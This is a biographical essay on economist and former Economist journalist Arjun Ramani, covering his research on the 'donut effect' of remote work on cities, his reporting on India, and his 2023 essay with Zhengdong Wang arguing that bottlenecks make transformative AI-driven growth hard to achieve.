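# Arjun Ramani: career and writing on the economics of AI

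## Education, early research and the way into journalism

Arjun Ramani is an economist and former journalist. He is a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studies technological change and innovation. He came to MIT from a staff post at The Economist, the London weekly. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), he is known mostly for a 2023 essay he wrote with Zhengdong Wang of Google DeepMind. It is about whether AI could lift growth per person above roughly 3% a year, a rate that no leading economy has sustained.

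Output per person doubles in about 23 years if it grows at 3% a year, and in about seven years at 10%. Poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by adopting methods from richer ones. The richest countries have nobody to copy, so their long-run growth depends on productivity growth, meaning increases in the output an economy gets from a given amount of work and other inputs. Ramani and Wang define AI as transformative if it is observed to lift growth in output per person well above that historical ceiling, regardless of how well it does on tests.

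### Random graphs, Stanford and student data journalism

Ramani's first research was in computational mathematics. In high school in West Lafayette, Indiana, he contacted David Gleich, a computer scientist at Purdue University, to learn about computing techniques, and they worked together for more than a year, according to Purdue University's *WL high school student mentored by Purdue prof takes third* (2017). The project won third place and $150,000 in the Regeneron Science Talent Search, a national contest that more than 1,700 high-school seniors entered that year, according to Society for Science's *Teen Scientist Researches New Approach to Neurological Damage* (2017).

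*Coin-flipping, ball-dropping, and grass-hopping for generating random graphs* (Ramani, Eikmeier and Gleich, 2017) explained two faster ways to generate random networks. Researchers use such networks to test whether chance alone would produce a pattern they find in a real one, such as a large number of triangles of mutual friends. For most network models no formula gives the answer, so they generate hundreds or thousands of random networks and count the triangles in each. The obvious method flips a weighted coin for every possible link. This takes n² flips for n people, and nearly all of them produce no link because real networks are sparse. Ball-dropping assigns links to randomly chosen pairs, which is easy to program but sometimes picks the same pair twice. Grass-hopping draws a random number for how many flips would fail before the next success, then skips to that success, so it does work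 only for links that will exist.

Grass-hopping needs a run of coins with the same weight, but in some useful models the weights vary from pair to pair. A Kronecker graph starts from a small table of probabilities and multiplies it by itself repeatedly. Ten copies of a two-by-two table give more than a million cells. Each cell is a product of ten numbers drawn from the same four, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so there are at most 286 different probabilities. A program can therefore group the cells by probability and hop through each group separately. The paper's new contribution was a connection between these repeated products and Morton codes, a way of interleaving digits, which lets the program turn a position within a group back into a row and a column. The three wrote the paper as a tutorial for undergraduates, with code to run.

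At Stanford, Ramani studied mathematics and computer science before declaring economics in his third year, according to a 2021 profile from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *Arjun Ramani, BA '21, MS '22*. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in computer science with a specialization in AI. He also debated competitively and reached the quarterfinals of the US Universities Debating Championship, according to his biography at the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships for graduate study. Ramani told SIEPR that public arguments seemed to need objective evidence, because without it people "talked past each other".

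Ramani looked for that evidence at The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, where he edited the data section. Working at the paper convinced him and a fellow student, Nik Marda, that the university's data should be available in one place, so they founded the Stanford Open Data Project. In an interview with North by Northwestern, a student magazine at Northwestern University, Ramani suggested that no such source existed because Stanford either hadn't invested in the idea or had chosen to keep some figures private. The project's *Stanford Open Data Portal* was working by September 2019. The project promised that the portal would bring together data on university finances, student life and academics, along with tools for analysis.

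The founders also wanted student activists to be able to build petitions on the data, and they planned a public list of data sets that students had requested and the university had failed to provide. They worked with students at Northwestern on a handbook for other campuses, including a part on privacy and how to choose data. Ramani was cautious about campus surveys, in which students report on themselves and the answers are hard to check. In April 2021 the project held an online weekend contest with $5,500 in prizes, according to All Hackathons' *Stanford Open Datathon*. The contest's tracks included data journalism and policy advocacy, according to the University of Adelaide's *Stanford Open Data Project Datathon*.

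The Stanford Daily's Data Team also analyzed course and degree records. *Stanford in the 2010s* tracked degrees by subject and found that human biology was the most popular major until 2013–14. By the class of 2019, computer science was 200 degrees ahead of any other subject. A follow-up in The Stanford Daily (2020) compared Stanford with Yale, Princeton, Harvard and MIT and found that computer science was among the fastest-growing subjects at each. *The rise of AI in Stanford's CS curricula* (2021) examined the course catalog and found that the number of AI classes and their enrollment had both grown over ten years. These articles are the team's work, so they are better evidence of the setting in which Ramani learned journalism than of his own reporting.

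He also worked on the Stanford Tech History Project, a student study of how technology had changed at the university and in Silicon Valley since 2010. The project drew on more than 50 data sets and 80 interviews and produced a 370-page report, according to The Stanford Daily.

Between terms he worked in several areas of economics. A course on development led to a summer in Ghana, where he worked for a Stanford-based initiative to expand a mobile payment system. At the White House Council of Economic Advisers, he studied how policy could raise growth in lagging regions of the United States. He also worked at the financial firm Citadel, on an emerging-markets trading desk according to a speaker's biography from the Council for Quality Growth. As a research assistant at SIEPR, he helped develop the curriculum of a new Stanford course on the economics of AI. He did all of this by the end of 2021,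 so his interest in the economics of AI predates the chatbot boom that began in late 2022.

### The donut effect

Ramani's main research so far is about remote work and cities. It grew out of his undergraduate thesis, which won Stanford's Kennedy Prize for the best thesis in the social sciences. He developed the research with Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who had long studied working from home.

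*The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (Ramani and Bloom, 2021) opens with a prediction people had made since the internet arrived, that remote work would end the dominance of big cities. Remote work rose slowly over two decades, but New York and San Francisco still grew. Magazines revived the prediction when the pandemic sent office workers home. The episode is an example of slow diffusion, where diffusion means the spread of a technology into actual use. Much of the technology had been around for years, but it took a lockdown to change how people used it. Ramani and Bloom wanted to know who was moving, and how far.

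They measured housing costs with indices of rents and home values from Zillow, the property website. To track moves by people and firms, they used a freedom-of-information request to get the US Postal Service's monthly counts of change-of-address forms for every zip code over four years. Earlier studies had relied on cell-phone data, which is more likely to pick up temporary stays, or on moving-company records that covered only moves between states. Household forms don't give the number of people moving, so the paper counted each as 2.5 people, the average American household size. The Postal Service also reported any monthly count of ten or fewer as zero, for privacy, and the paper replaced those zeros with five. Neither choice seems to drive the results, since leaving the zeros alone made little difference and assuming a larger household size made the main findings stronger.

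They then sorted zip codes into four groups: the central business district (zip codes centered within two kilometers of the official downtown point), the densest 10% of zip codes, the next 40%, and the least dense half. Rents and home values in the groups had moved roughly in parallel before the pandemic but diverged afterward. In the twelve largest metropolitan areas, rent growth downtown had fallen about 20 percentage points behind the least dense group by January 2021. For home values, the gap was almost 15 points by March. Over the first year, the downtowns lost about 15% of their residents and 14% of their business establishments, relative to the earlier trend, while the least dense half gained about 2% in both. Ramani and Bloom called this pattern of growing suburbs around an emptier center the "donut effect".

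Density and distance from downtown go together, so the groups alone can't separate their effects. For that the paper ran a regression across zip codes:

$$\%\Delta price_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\%\Delta price_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 \ln density_i + \beta_3 \ln distance_i + \psi_m + \epsilon_i$$

The left side of the equation is the change in rents or home values in zip code *i* from February 2020 to February 2021. The right side has the previous change, population density, distance from the business district, and a term ψ for each metropolitan area, which absorbs anything that affected the whole area equally. Rents fell more in zip codes that were denser, closer to downtown, or home to more people whose jobs could be done remotely. The pattern was less consistent for home values, where the coefficient on remote-capable jobs changed sign. Ramani and Bloom could only suggest a reason, which is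 that some remote workers leave but those who stay may want an extra room.

To test whether any large shock would affect cities this way, the paper repeated the home-value comparison for the Great Recession and the September 11 attacks and found no such split in either. The effect was clear in the twelve largest areas, milder in those ranked 13th to 50th, and close to absent in the rest.

The other main result contradicted the magazine stories. People were moving within metropolitan areas far more than between them, and home values had risen faster in the denser metros. To explain this, Ramani and Bloom built a model with one large metro and one small one, each with a center and a suburb. People choose where to live by weighing wages, amenities, rent and commuting. Commuting costs 1 from the center and some larger number *x* from the suburb. Under hybrid work, people commute on only a share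 π of days, so the costs drop to π and π*x*. Survey answers put π at about 0.6, or three days a week in the office, which cuts the extra commuting cost of living in the suburb by 40%. Some people therefore move outward, but they stay in the same metro because they still have to go to the office. Under fully remote work, the commuting cost is zero everywhere, and people spread out between metros too.

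Hybrid work matched the data better, and the paper took this as evidence that hybrid work would be the norm after the pandemic. That reading is fair but weakly supported, because the model allows only a few stylized outcomes and a single year of data could not settle the question. The authors also offered other explanations, including that many moves between cities might prove temporary and that booming tech and finance incomes were holding up prices in the big metros.

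Later versions used more data and softened the May 2021 abstract's finding of no major movement across cities. In the revised abstract, Ramani and Bloom wrote that most households leaving city centers moved to suburbs of the same city, but some moved to small metros and a few to rural areas, and that hybrid work kept "most, though not all" workers near their jobs. By the time of a 2023 conference presentation, *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on US (Global) Cities*, Ramani, Bloom and Joel Alcedo had added address records from the company Data Axle and spending records from Mastercard, where Alcedo worked.

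The journal version, *How working from home reshapes cities*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2024. Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom (2024) extended the finding beyond the United States and concluded that the effect was larger and more persistent in cities with more remote work. Across 118 cities worldwide, spending in the suburbs grew about 10 to 15 percentage points more than in the centers, according to City Journal's *Taking Stock of the Work from Home Revolution*. Rush-hour car trips from American suburbs to city centers were down about 20%.

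SIEPR's *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists* reports that 58% of the households that left the centers of the twelve biggest American cities stayed in the same metropolitan area, while 29% went to smaller cities, 9% to another of the twelve and 4% to the countryside. It puts the whole 58% in the suburbs, as the paper's abstract does, but City Journal splits the group into 36% who moved to the suburbs and 22% who moved to other dense districts. If that split is right, the moves fit the donut pattern less neatly than the name implies. On either count, about two in five left their metropolitan area, so the revised abstract's softer wording was better.

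The reported loss of downtown residents also shrank, from 15% in the first paper to 8% in the journal version. The two figures may cover different areas, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that half of those residents came back. The 2021 paper defined downtowns by a two-kilometer radius. For the later study, SIEPR reports a radius of two miles and City Journal reports ten miles, and a wider circle includes more people who had less reason to leave. Home values don't suggest a return either, since SIEPR reports a gap of 40 percentage points between centers and suburbs, compared with almost 15 in early 2021.

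The prediction about hybrid work has held up well. Ramani and Bloom had warned in a 2021 policy brief that the donut effect might reverse once the pandemic eased, but it stopped growing and persisted. According to City Journal, Americans still spent roughly 30% of workdays at home in the first half of 2024, down from about 60% in the spring of 2020. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed 63 citations of the working paper by October 2025.

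### From research to reporting

In 2021 Ramani was already considering a doctorate, according to SIEPR, but he went to The Economist first. He started as an intern in the business section, on a grant from a foundation that supports financial journalism. Macro Hive's *The End of Financial Districts*, a summary of the donut paper, described him as on leave from his master's program to write for The Economist. He later completed the degree.

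Ramani explains most clearly what attracted him to The Economist in the Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation's *Arjun Ramani starts at The Economist as a Marjorie Deane intern* (2021). On his first day he sat in on meetings where writers pitched opinion pieces and defended them before the rest of the editorial staff. He wrote that he was drawn to the paper by "a culture of open debate where academic curiosity and witty language collide". That is easy to believe of a former debater, but it explains his interest in The Economist better than his decision to put off the doctorate.

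Ramani continued his research with Bloom while reporting from London, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He also offered there to talk to anyone interested in journalism or research.

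## Reporting at The Economist and the move to MIT

Ramani's journalism is harder to trace than his research because The Economist prints most of its articles without a byline. What he wrote there is known mainly from his own posts, interviews and biographies. Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, asked him about the practice in a May 2024 podcast interview, *Arjun Ramani and Thomas Easton Decode India's Changing Economic Landscape*. She expected readers to look for named writers once language models could produce decent unsigned articles. Ramani thought that was possible, but he said the market had room for one paper without bylines, and that anonymity gave The Economist a consistent outlook and a better internal culture. Unsigned articles also have to fit the paper's editorial position, so they are weaker evidence of his own views than interviews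 or signed essays.

After his internship he became the paper's global business and economics correspondent, based in London. He first covered technology and finance, then turned to AI after 2022, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships. In 2023 he moved to India to cover its economy ahead of the 2024 general election.

### London: companies, finance and AI

Ramani wrote or co-wrote six cover stories. He gives the subjects of five on his Effective Altruism Forum profile: venture capital, the academic economics profession, the globalization of innovation, technological competition between the United States and China, and the risks of AI. He was still in London when he wrote the profile, so the sixth may have come later. The Council for Quality Growth also lists features on economic policy during the pandemic and on a new way to measure how concentrated inflation is.

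His own posts link him to two articles from early 2023. The first, The Economist's *How technology is redrawing the boundaries of the firm*, applied a 1937 idea from the economist Ronald Coase to remote work. Coase asked why some work happens inside companies while other work goes through the market. He answered that a firm does a job itself when this costs less than finding, contracting with and checking an outsider.

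Video calls, shared messaging and freelance platforms make outsiders cheaper to use, so by Coase's reasoning companies should give them more work. Micha Kaufman, who runs Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, told The Economist that firms were getting better at judging people by their output instead of their hours. A firm that can do this has less reason to care whether the person is an employee. The article compared the result to the "putting-out" system that came before factories, in which craftsmen worked at home for piece rates.

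Most of the figures were consistent with a rise in outsourcing. Skilled American freelancers earned an estimated $247bn in 2021, up from about $135bn in 2018. In a survey of nearly 500 American firms by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 18% were using more independent contractors than in earlier years and 2% were using fewer. For large listed firms in America and Europe, The Economist divided the amount each firm had committed to buy from outsiders over the coming year by its cost of sales. The average doubled from 11% in 2005 to 22% in the latest data. The Economist warned that this measure misses some kinds of outsourcing. The two averages also don't show how much of the rise came after the pandemic began, so they are better evidence for Coase's general idea than for a recent shift.

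The article also reported that jobs in technology, finance and professional services, where remote work is easiest, had grown six percentage points more in rural America than in San Francisco and New York since the end of 2019. This is compatible with Ramani's research with Bloom, which found that most people who left city centers stayed in the same metropolitan area. Rural areas had few such jobs to begin with, so a modest number of new ones was a large percentage increase.

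The link to the second article is looser. On February 4, 2023, Ramani posted about why large-scale AI research had moved from universities to companies. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* is on the same subject, and a university catalog record, Carmona's *Battle of the boffins. The race of the AI labs heats up* (2023), lists its print date as the same day. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had launched the previous November, drew a million users in five days. Microsoft had just invested $10bn in OpenAI and wanted similar abilities in much of the software it sold. Those sums largely explain the shift from universities to companies. Large models need a lot of computing power, and companies, unlike university departments, have a way to earn back what they spend on it by putting the models into products.

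Ramani's other writing on AI includes an article on the human premium, the extra value people place on something because a human made or did it. Rajagopalan also credited him with a piece on how slowly employers were working out how to use the technology.

### India

Ramani spent about a year in India, where his main work was "The India Express", a six-part special report published at the end of April 2024. He wrote it with Thomas Easton, the paper's Mumbai bureau chief, who had been in the country for five years. They disagreed about how far India's growth would go, and the interview with Rajagopalan is useful because they debated this under their own names.

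Easton was the optimist. When he arrived, banks were full of bad loans and companies weren't investing, and he had watched both recover. He was struck by how fast things could now move. Tata, an Indian conglomerate, proposed an iPhone plant in the state of Tamil Nadu in May 2020 and had it fully running in 2022. Easton thought it mattered that the country wanted to grow and kept improving little by little, but not whether the growth rate turned out to be 3% or 9%.

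Ramani cared about the growth rate because growth compounds. After 30 years, an economy growing at 3% a year is about 2.4 times as large, and one growing at 9% is about 13 times as large. He put India's growth at about 6.5% and expected that to last a few more years, but he was less sure it could last for decades. Growth had fallen to about 4% by 2019, so he thought some of the optimism came from an ordinary upturn in the business cycle.

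Manufacturing was a large part of that doubt. It made up only about 13–14% of India's gross value added (roughly, its total output), and the share had fallen over the previous decade. China and the fast-growing "Asian Tigers" were moving above 30% when they were at India's income level, about $2,500 a person. Factories helped those countries catch up because manufactured goods can be sold abroad and firms in international supply chains can easily adopt foreign technology. Ramani thought this route had become harder because China can already meet much of the world's demand, and factories are more automated than they were 30 years ago, so cheap labor is less of an advantage.

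He also pointed to a law that requires firms with more than 100 workers to get government permission before dismissing anyone. This gives companies a reason to stay small, and in many states the number of firms drops off just past that size. The law is hard to change because the constitution gives the states control over land and agriculture and a share in labor law, so broad reform means winning over 28 very different states. As a cautionary example, Ramani cited the national government's attempt to free up agricultural markets. He thought the idea was probably good, but the government barely consulted farmers, the states or the opposition, and it had to repeal the laws. He didn't rule out a better process next time, though he saw few signs of one.

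Ramani took the iPhone seriously as the best case for optimism. Indian plants were reportedly assembling about 14% of the world's iPhones that year. The government had paid out less than $1bn under its subsidy scheme, and he thought the money mattered less than what it signalled to companies. People at Foxconn, which assembles phones for Apple, had told the two reporters that the scheme convinced them the government would clear obstacles to things like acquiring land and building workers' dormitories. Apart from this success, though, Ramani saw little change in India's manufacturing and export figures.

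India's tariffs on imported components also worked against its subsidies. The tariffs were meant to push Apple and Foxconn toward local suppliers, but the local supply chain was still thin, so companies ended up spending the subsidy on the tariff. The government had recently cut the component tariff from 15% to 10%, which Ramani took as evidence that it was learning. Easton was more tolerant of heavy-handed intervention. He said more than 30 companies signed up to make computers in India after officials threatened to restrict computer imports. Rajagopalan replied that nobody can count the companies that never start because the rules might change overnight.

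They differed over jobs too. Easton believed that almost nobody in India was out of work, because the official figures miss street sellers who work from dawn into the night. Ramani agreed that unemployment was low overall, but he was more concerned about the kind of work people had. Only about 20–25% of workers drew a regular wage, and these workers were the most likely to use technology and machinery and to see their pay rise. Consumption per person was growing by just 2–3% a year, which suggested to him that the labor market was weak.

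On schools, Easton admired the private coaching academies that let families get around the state. Ramani answered that only a small share of Indians can afford them. He blamed the poor condition of public schools on local governments' lack of money and staff. By his figures, about 15% of India's government employees work at the local level, against about 60% in the United States or China. Local bodies account for about 3% of public spending, against roughly 27% in the United States and half in China. Many city residents can't name their mayor, and mayors have little power to help them. He passed on one proposal from former finance commission officials to let each locality keep a third of the goods and services tax raised there, which would give it revenue and a reason to help local business.

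Ramani made the stronger argument about the long run. Easton's examples show that single projects can go quickly in India, but the national figures Ramani cited show that such projects had not yet produced a manufacturing boom. National figures lag behind new factories, so in 2024 they were a reason for doubt but did not settle the question.

According to his Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships biography, India gave Ramani "a much deeper appreciation for the social and institutional barriers" that slow technology adoption and catch-up growth. In the interview, he described three such barriers: dismissal rules, tariffs and weak local government. India can still copy inventions from richer countries, but each of these barriers slows their spread. For instance, a company that stays under 100 workers has less use for equipment that pays off only at a large scale.

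### AI in his own job

Ramani was also cautious about what AI could do for journalists. He told Rajagopalan that The Economist had a company license for AI tools, and that he and some colleagues had built one that caught breaches of the style guide and suggested ways to shorten a draft. He used chatbots with web search to gather sources, then clicked through to check them. He guessed that all this raised his productivity by 5–10%, or perhaps less than 5%.

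He reasoned that a journalist's job is to bring in information from the outside world that other people don't have, so a journalist adds nothing by reporting what a chatbot can already find. He compared the news business to a financial market, where traders compete to act on new information and need an edge. On this view, reporting is a bottleneck, meaning an essential step that is hard to improve or replace and so limits the gains from improving everything else. He didn't expect the writing itself to change much either, because he works out what he believes by writing it down.

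That was one person's guess about the tools of May 2024, and it leaves out a kind of journalism that Ramani did. The article on the boundaries of firms relied partly on calculations from employment records and company accounts. AI can speed up that kind of analysis even when it finds no new facts.

He could imagine a larger change, in which readers ask a chatbot for a news digest suited to their interests and style. The Economist might then write fewer articles and supply its reporting directly to such systems. He wasn't convinced, and thought digests and articles could coexist, as podcasts and articles already do.

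### Awards and the doctorate

The Wincott Foundation, which gives British awards for economic and financial journalism, shortlisted Ramani and his colleague Callum Williams jointly for its 2023 Journalist of the Year award, as Tony Major reported in *Wincott shortlists*. They were the runners-up in a field of 36 entries, according to Major (2024), in *Philip Aldrick of Bloomberg named Journalist of the Year 2023*, though Ramani's biographies mention only the shortlisting. The judges debated at length before choosing Aldrick. They praised the pair's three articles on AI as deeply researched and balanced, on a subject "often characterised by wild conjecture".

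Ramani then left for MIT to pursue the doctorate he had put off. In 2025 he won a Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowship for New Americans, which provides $90,000 over two years for graduate study (Mongo, *Four from MIT awarded 2025 Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowships*, 2025). The program chose 30 fellows from 2,617 applications that year (Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, *Meet the Class of 2025 Paul & Daisy Soros Fellows*, 2025).

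According to Mongo, he hopes his research there on technological change can inform policies and business practices that lead to broadly shared growth. In October 2025 EconPapers listed only one working paper under his name, the 2021 study of the donut effect, and still gave Stanford as his workplace. The listing omits even his 2024 journal article, so it is weak evidence of what he has worked on since.

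## The essay with Zhengdong Wang and its argument

Ramani was still covering business and economics from London when he and Wang wrote *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published it on June 26, 2023, according to the reading log *What I Read* (2023).

Wang was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, where he was working on some of the technical problems that the essay lists as unsolved. Ramani knew the economics, and he also knew some of the people whose expectations the essay was meant to lower. He told the writer Jasmine Sun in *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)* that he had interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI and other Silicon Valley figures about their worldviews for an article he began reporting in 2022. Both men wrote the essay in a personal capacity. This mattered for Wang because one slogan it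 questions came from the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, who had described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

Ramani and Wang acknowledged that others had made their points first. They added an explanation of how those points fit together, based on the idea of a bottleneck.

### Why the slowest step matters most

Many AI labs want to build a system that does every economically valuable task at least as well as people do. Ramani and Wang preferred to judge AI by economic growth, because any list of tasks drawn up in advance may leave out work that nobody thought of. Wang returned to this worry in his *2024 letter* (2024), one of his yearly essays on AI. He wrote that researchers need tests that are quick to run and easy to score, and then spend their days raising the score, which may not mean much for the ability they care about. In his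 invented example, a researcher picks the model with the best result on a college entrance exam, and it fails because users find it boring. Growth is harder to game than an exam, but it is a slow measure because a technology shows up in national accounts only after people have put it to use.

The essay's economic argument starts with the Baumol effect, in which sectors that don't become more productive grow relatively expensive, take a larger share of spending and slow overall growth. In a 1965 paper on wages in the performing arts, William Baumol and William Bowen observed that a violinist's hourly output in a Schubert quartet is more or less fixed, according to The Economist's *Love and conflict*. As other industries become more productive and raise wages, concert halls have to pay more too or lose their violinists, so concerts become more expensive relative to other things. Ramani and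 Wang point to televisions and food, which technology has made cheap, and to healthcare and education, which take up a growing share of household budgets because nobody has found a way to make them much more efficient.

Ramani and Wang illustrate the effect with an economy that produces only think pieces and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't improve construction. Think pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, so people still want buildings, and the economy may only double in size.

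The essay doesn't show the arithmetic, but a simple version gives the same answer. Suppose a share *s* of all work becomes *k* times faster, the rest stays as it was, and people want the two outputs in fixed proportions. The total speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the time the work now takes: the untouched part, plus what is left of the faster part. If writing is half of all work and becomes 100 times faster, the gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. These other cases are illustrations too, not estimates of anything:

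| Share of work that AI speeds up | Gain if that work is 100 times faster | Gain if that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

As long as some essential work stays unautomated, the gain has a ceiling that further improvement in everything else can't raise. Only the bottom row has no such ceiling. In the top row, construction goes from half of all work to 99% of it as writers retrain as builders, an extreme form of the Baumol effect.

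Even with a bottleneck, the ceiling on output can be very high. Automating 99% of work would still be an enormous event, since an economy growing at 3% a year needs about 130 years to become 50 times as large. The numbers also depend on how people spend, as the essay concedes in a footnote. If people always spent half their money on writing, however cheap it got, the same 100-fold boost would make the economy ten times as large instead of twice as large. A doubling spread over 50 years adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, but a doubling within 20 years adds about 3.5, which is enough by itself to exceed the historical ceiling on growth. The bottleneck argument therefore works well against growth that keeps accelerating, but less well against a couple of very fast decades.

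Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Ramani and Wang mention the parallel but credit it to Gustafson's law, which is actually an optimistic response to Amdahl's law. It holds that when part of a job gets faster, people can use the spare capacity to take on bigger jobs.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to research. In their model, explosive growth is plausible if AI automates all production, including research. AI would then discover ways to improve AI, and a nearly unlimited number of AI researchers could work on any problem. But if AI automates only most of production, or most of research, growth doesn't explode, because the remaining steps still need people, and the slow growth in their number limits the whole process.

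Ramani and Wang give the example of a science with two steps, summarizing papers and moving fluids between test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarizing, someone still has to move the fluids before there is another paper to summarize. They also borrow the economist Matt Clancy's comparison of invention to a class project that nobody may leave until every student has finished. Clancy concluded that partial automation brings "no acceleration at all". Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote more cautiously that bottlenecks *can* prevent explosive growth.

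The essay cites historical evidence that such bottlenecks matter. Research by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson found that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed productivity growth in the United States. Better engine software, for instance, improves a car less if its batteries and tires haven't kept up. But every technology in that record improved only some sectors, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen with one that improved nearly every sector at once, as the optimists expect AI to do.

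### Technical hurdles as they looked in 2023

In 2023 robotics was the obvious candidate for an essential step that AI does badly and that could hold everything else back. As Irving Wladawsky-Berger explains in a summary of the essay, Hans Moravec had noted in 1988 that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Language models had since improved enormously, but tying shoelaces was still an unsolved problem for robots, and OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. Ramani and Wang thought growth was highly unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in robotics, because housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve handling physical things.

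They listed other gaps in what AI could do, including in understanding cause and effect. A model that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions can go wrong when it starts acting for itself, because it treats its own earlier guesses as evidence about the world. Learning by trial and error can avoid this problem, but it requires a great deal of experience, some of it in the real world. The researcher François Chollet had argued that efficiency is the central issue, since a system with unlimited experience can do well without being able to generalize.

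The industry's main answer was to make models bigger, but Ramani and Wang doubted that this could go on for long. They cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that another tenfold increase in computing would need hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware. Other researchers had warned that high-quality training text might run out by 2026, and text written by models was not yet a good replacement. Ramani and Wang also took OpenAI's statement that it would not train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that the company had lost faith in scale. That is weak evidence, because a company can delay a project for many reasons. This part of the essay depends on one year's prices and plans, so it was always likely to become outdated sooner than the economics.

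The need for human judgment can also hold back AI development. Millions of people labeled training data, and an engineer told The Verge about paying up to $300 for a single example of a Socratic dialogue. Even methods that aimed to use less human feedback kept some human supervision.

The more lasting technical argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people haven't written down or can't. The writer Dan Wang gives the example of cooking: someone who has never cooked won't produce a great dish even with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe. Ramani and Zhengdong Wang often found that questions at work had no good answer online or in a book, though some expert knew the answer and had never recorded it. A model trained on text can't learn what nobody wrote. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had suggested getting past human performance by asking a model what a person of great wisdom and ability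 would do, but Ramani and Wang expected that to fail in many important settings. AI might instead have to learn on the job, which they found hard to imagine where mistakes have serious consequences, as in running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

Rare mistakes matter for ordinary automation too. A system can handle the common cases and still be unusable because of the "long tail" of odd ones that were never in its training data. Self-driving cars were the standard example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, collected 31 predictions about self-driving that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong, which shows that insiders were badly overoptimistic about timing but not that the cars would never arrive.

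Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached the estimate in their title by breaking the arrival of human-level, human-cost AI into necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, ten steps with a 70% chance each give an overall probability of less than 3%. Ramani and Wang didn't produce a number, but they reason in a similar way when they write that clearing every hurdle is far harder than clearing some of them. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. This matters because one breakthrough may clear several hurdles together.

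Ramani and Wang are also somewhat inconsistent about what counts as a hurdle. They admit that AI may not need to solve some, or even any, of these open problems, but they list them as bottlenecks because nobody can yet dismiss them. A bottleneck has to be essential, though, and they show only that these problems were unsolved.

### Rules, slow adoption and weak technologies

Ramani and Wang then argue that even if the technology keeps improving, it still has to reach the places where it would do the most good. They cite research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explained much of the variation in their incomes in the 20th century. Ramani made a similar point in 2025, when he told Sun that people who want faster progress pay too much attention to innovation and too little to diffusion, which depends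 on less glamorous things such as schools and competitive markets.

Several of the essay's examples are of technology that exists but goes unused. Supersonic airliners could not legally fly over the United States. In 1954 there were hopes that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s. Ramani's colleague Callum Williams, who shared his Wincott shortlisting, supplied the example of the London Underground, which pays train drivers nearly twice the national median although machines that could do some or all of the job have existed for decades. The investor Marc Andreessen, a technology enthusiast, wrote that "AI is already illegal for most of the economy". The bottlenecks are in housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which are all heavily regulated and together make up more than a third of American output.

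Companies can be slow to change even where the law allows it. Wladawsky-Berger adds that firms have to redesign how they work and retrain their staff before they benefit from a big invention, and that this takes considerable time.

AI might even create work. Williams pointed out that a homeowner can use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection to a neighbor's building plans in five minutes, which an official then has to answer. A lawyer he quoted expected contracts to get longer as AI drafted clauses for a thousand unlikely situations, which the two sides would then argue about for weeks.

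The economic effect of a new technology also depends on how much better it is than the old method. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the term "so-so technologies" for inventions that replace people without doing the job much better, such as the ordering kiosks in fast-food restaurants. The economic historian Robert Fogel similarly argued that railroads had added little to growth because canals and roads were nearly as good. Ramani and Wang saw many early uses of language models, including customer service and marketing copy, as so-so technologies.

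They also reinterpreted a much-quoted estimate by OpenAI's economists that about 19% of jobs had at least half their tasks exposed to GPT-4 and the software people might build on it. That leaves over 80% of jobs with less than half their tasks affected. By the formula above, a worker who gets instant help with half of a job becomes at most twice as productive. That would be very valuable to a company, but the job would still be far from automated.

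A footnote extends the point with a thought experiment from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. If the ancient Greeks had built machines to herd their sheep and make their pots, they would have had more sheep and pots per worker, but not antibiotics or airplanes. Copying human work therefore raises living standards less than doing what humans can't. Ramani later built on this idea, telling Sun that the most growth comes from AI that is good at things people are bad at. He said such uneven AI is also better for workers, because they keep an advantage in some tasks and can gain from trading with it.

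### The human premium

The last hurdle comes from a piece of journalism Ramani wrote a month before the essay, reproduced as *Love and conflict*. It is a thought experiment about what people would do in a world of extremely capable AI. One answer was to sell things that carry a human premium. Chess has had a revival even though computers have beaten the best players for decades, and most of the interest is in watching and playing other people. Teachers motivate students as well as passing on facts, and doctors give comfort as well as prescriptions. Even in business, somebody has to decide what is worth producing.

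The human premium slows growth in the same way as Baumol's quartet. As AI makes other things cheap, human work stays scarce and takes a growing share of spending. The premium differs greatly from the other hurdles because better AI can't remove a preference for people, whereas engineers may solve robotics and governments may repeal bad rules. If the preference is real, the bottom row of the table can't be reached.

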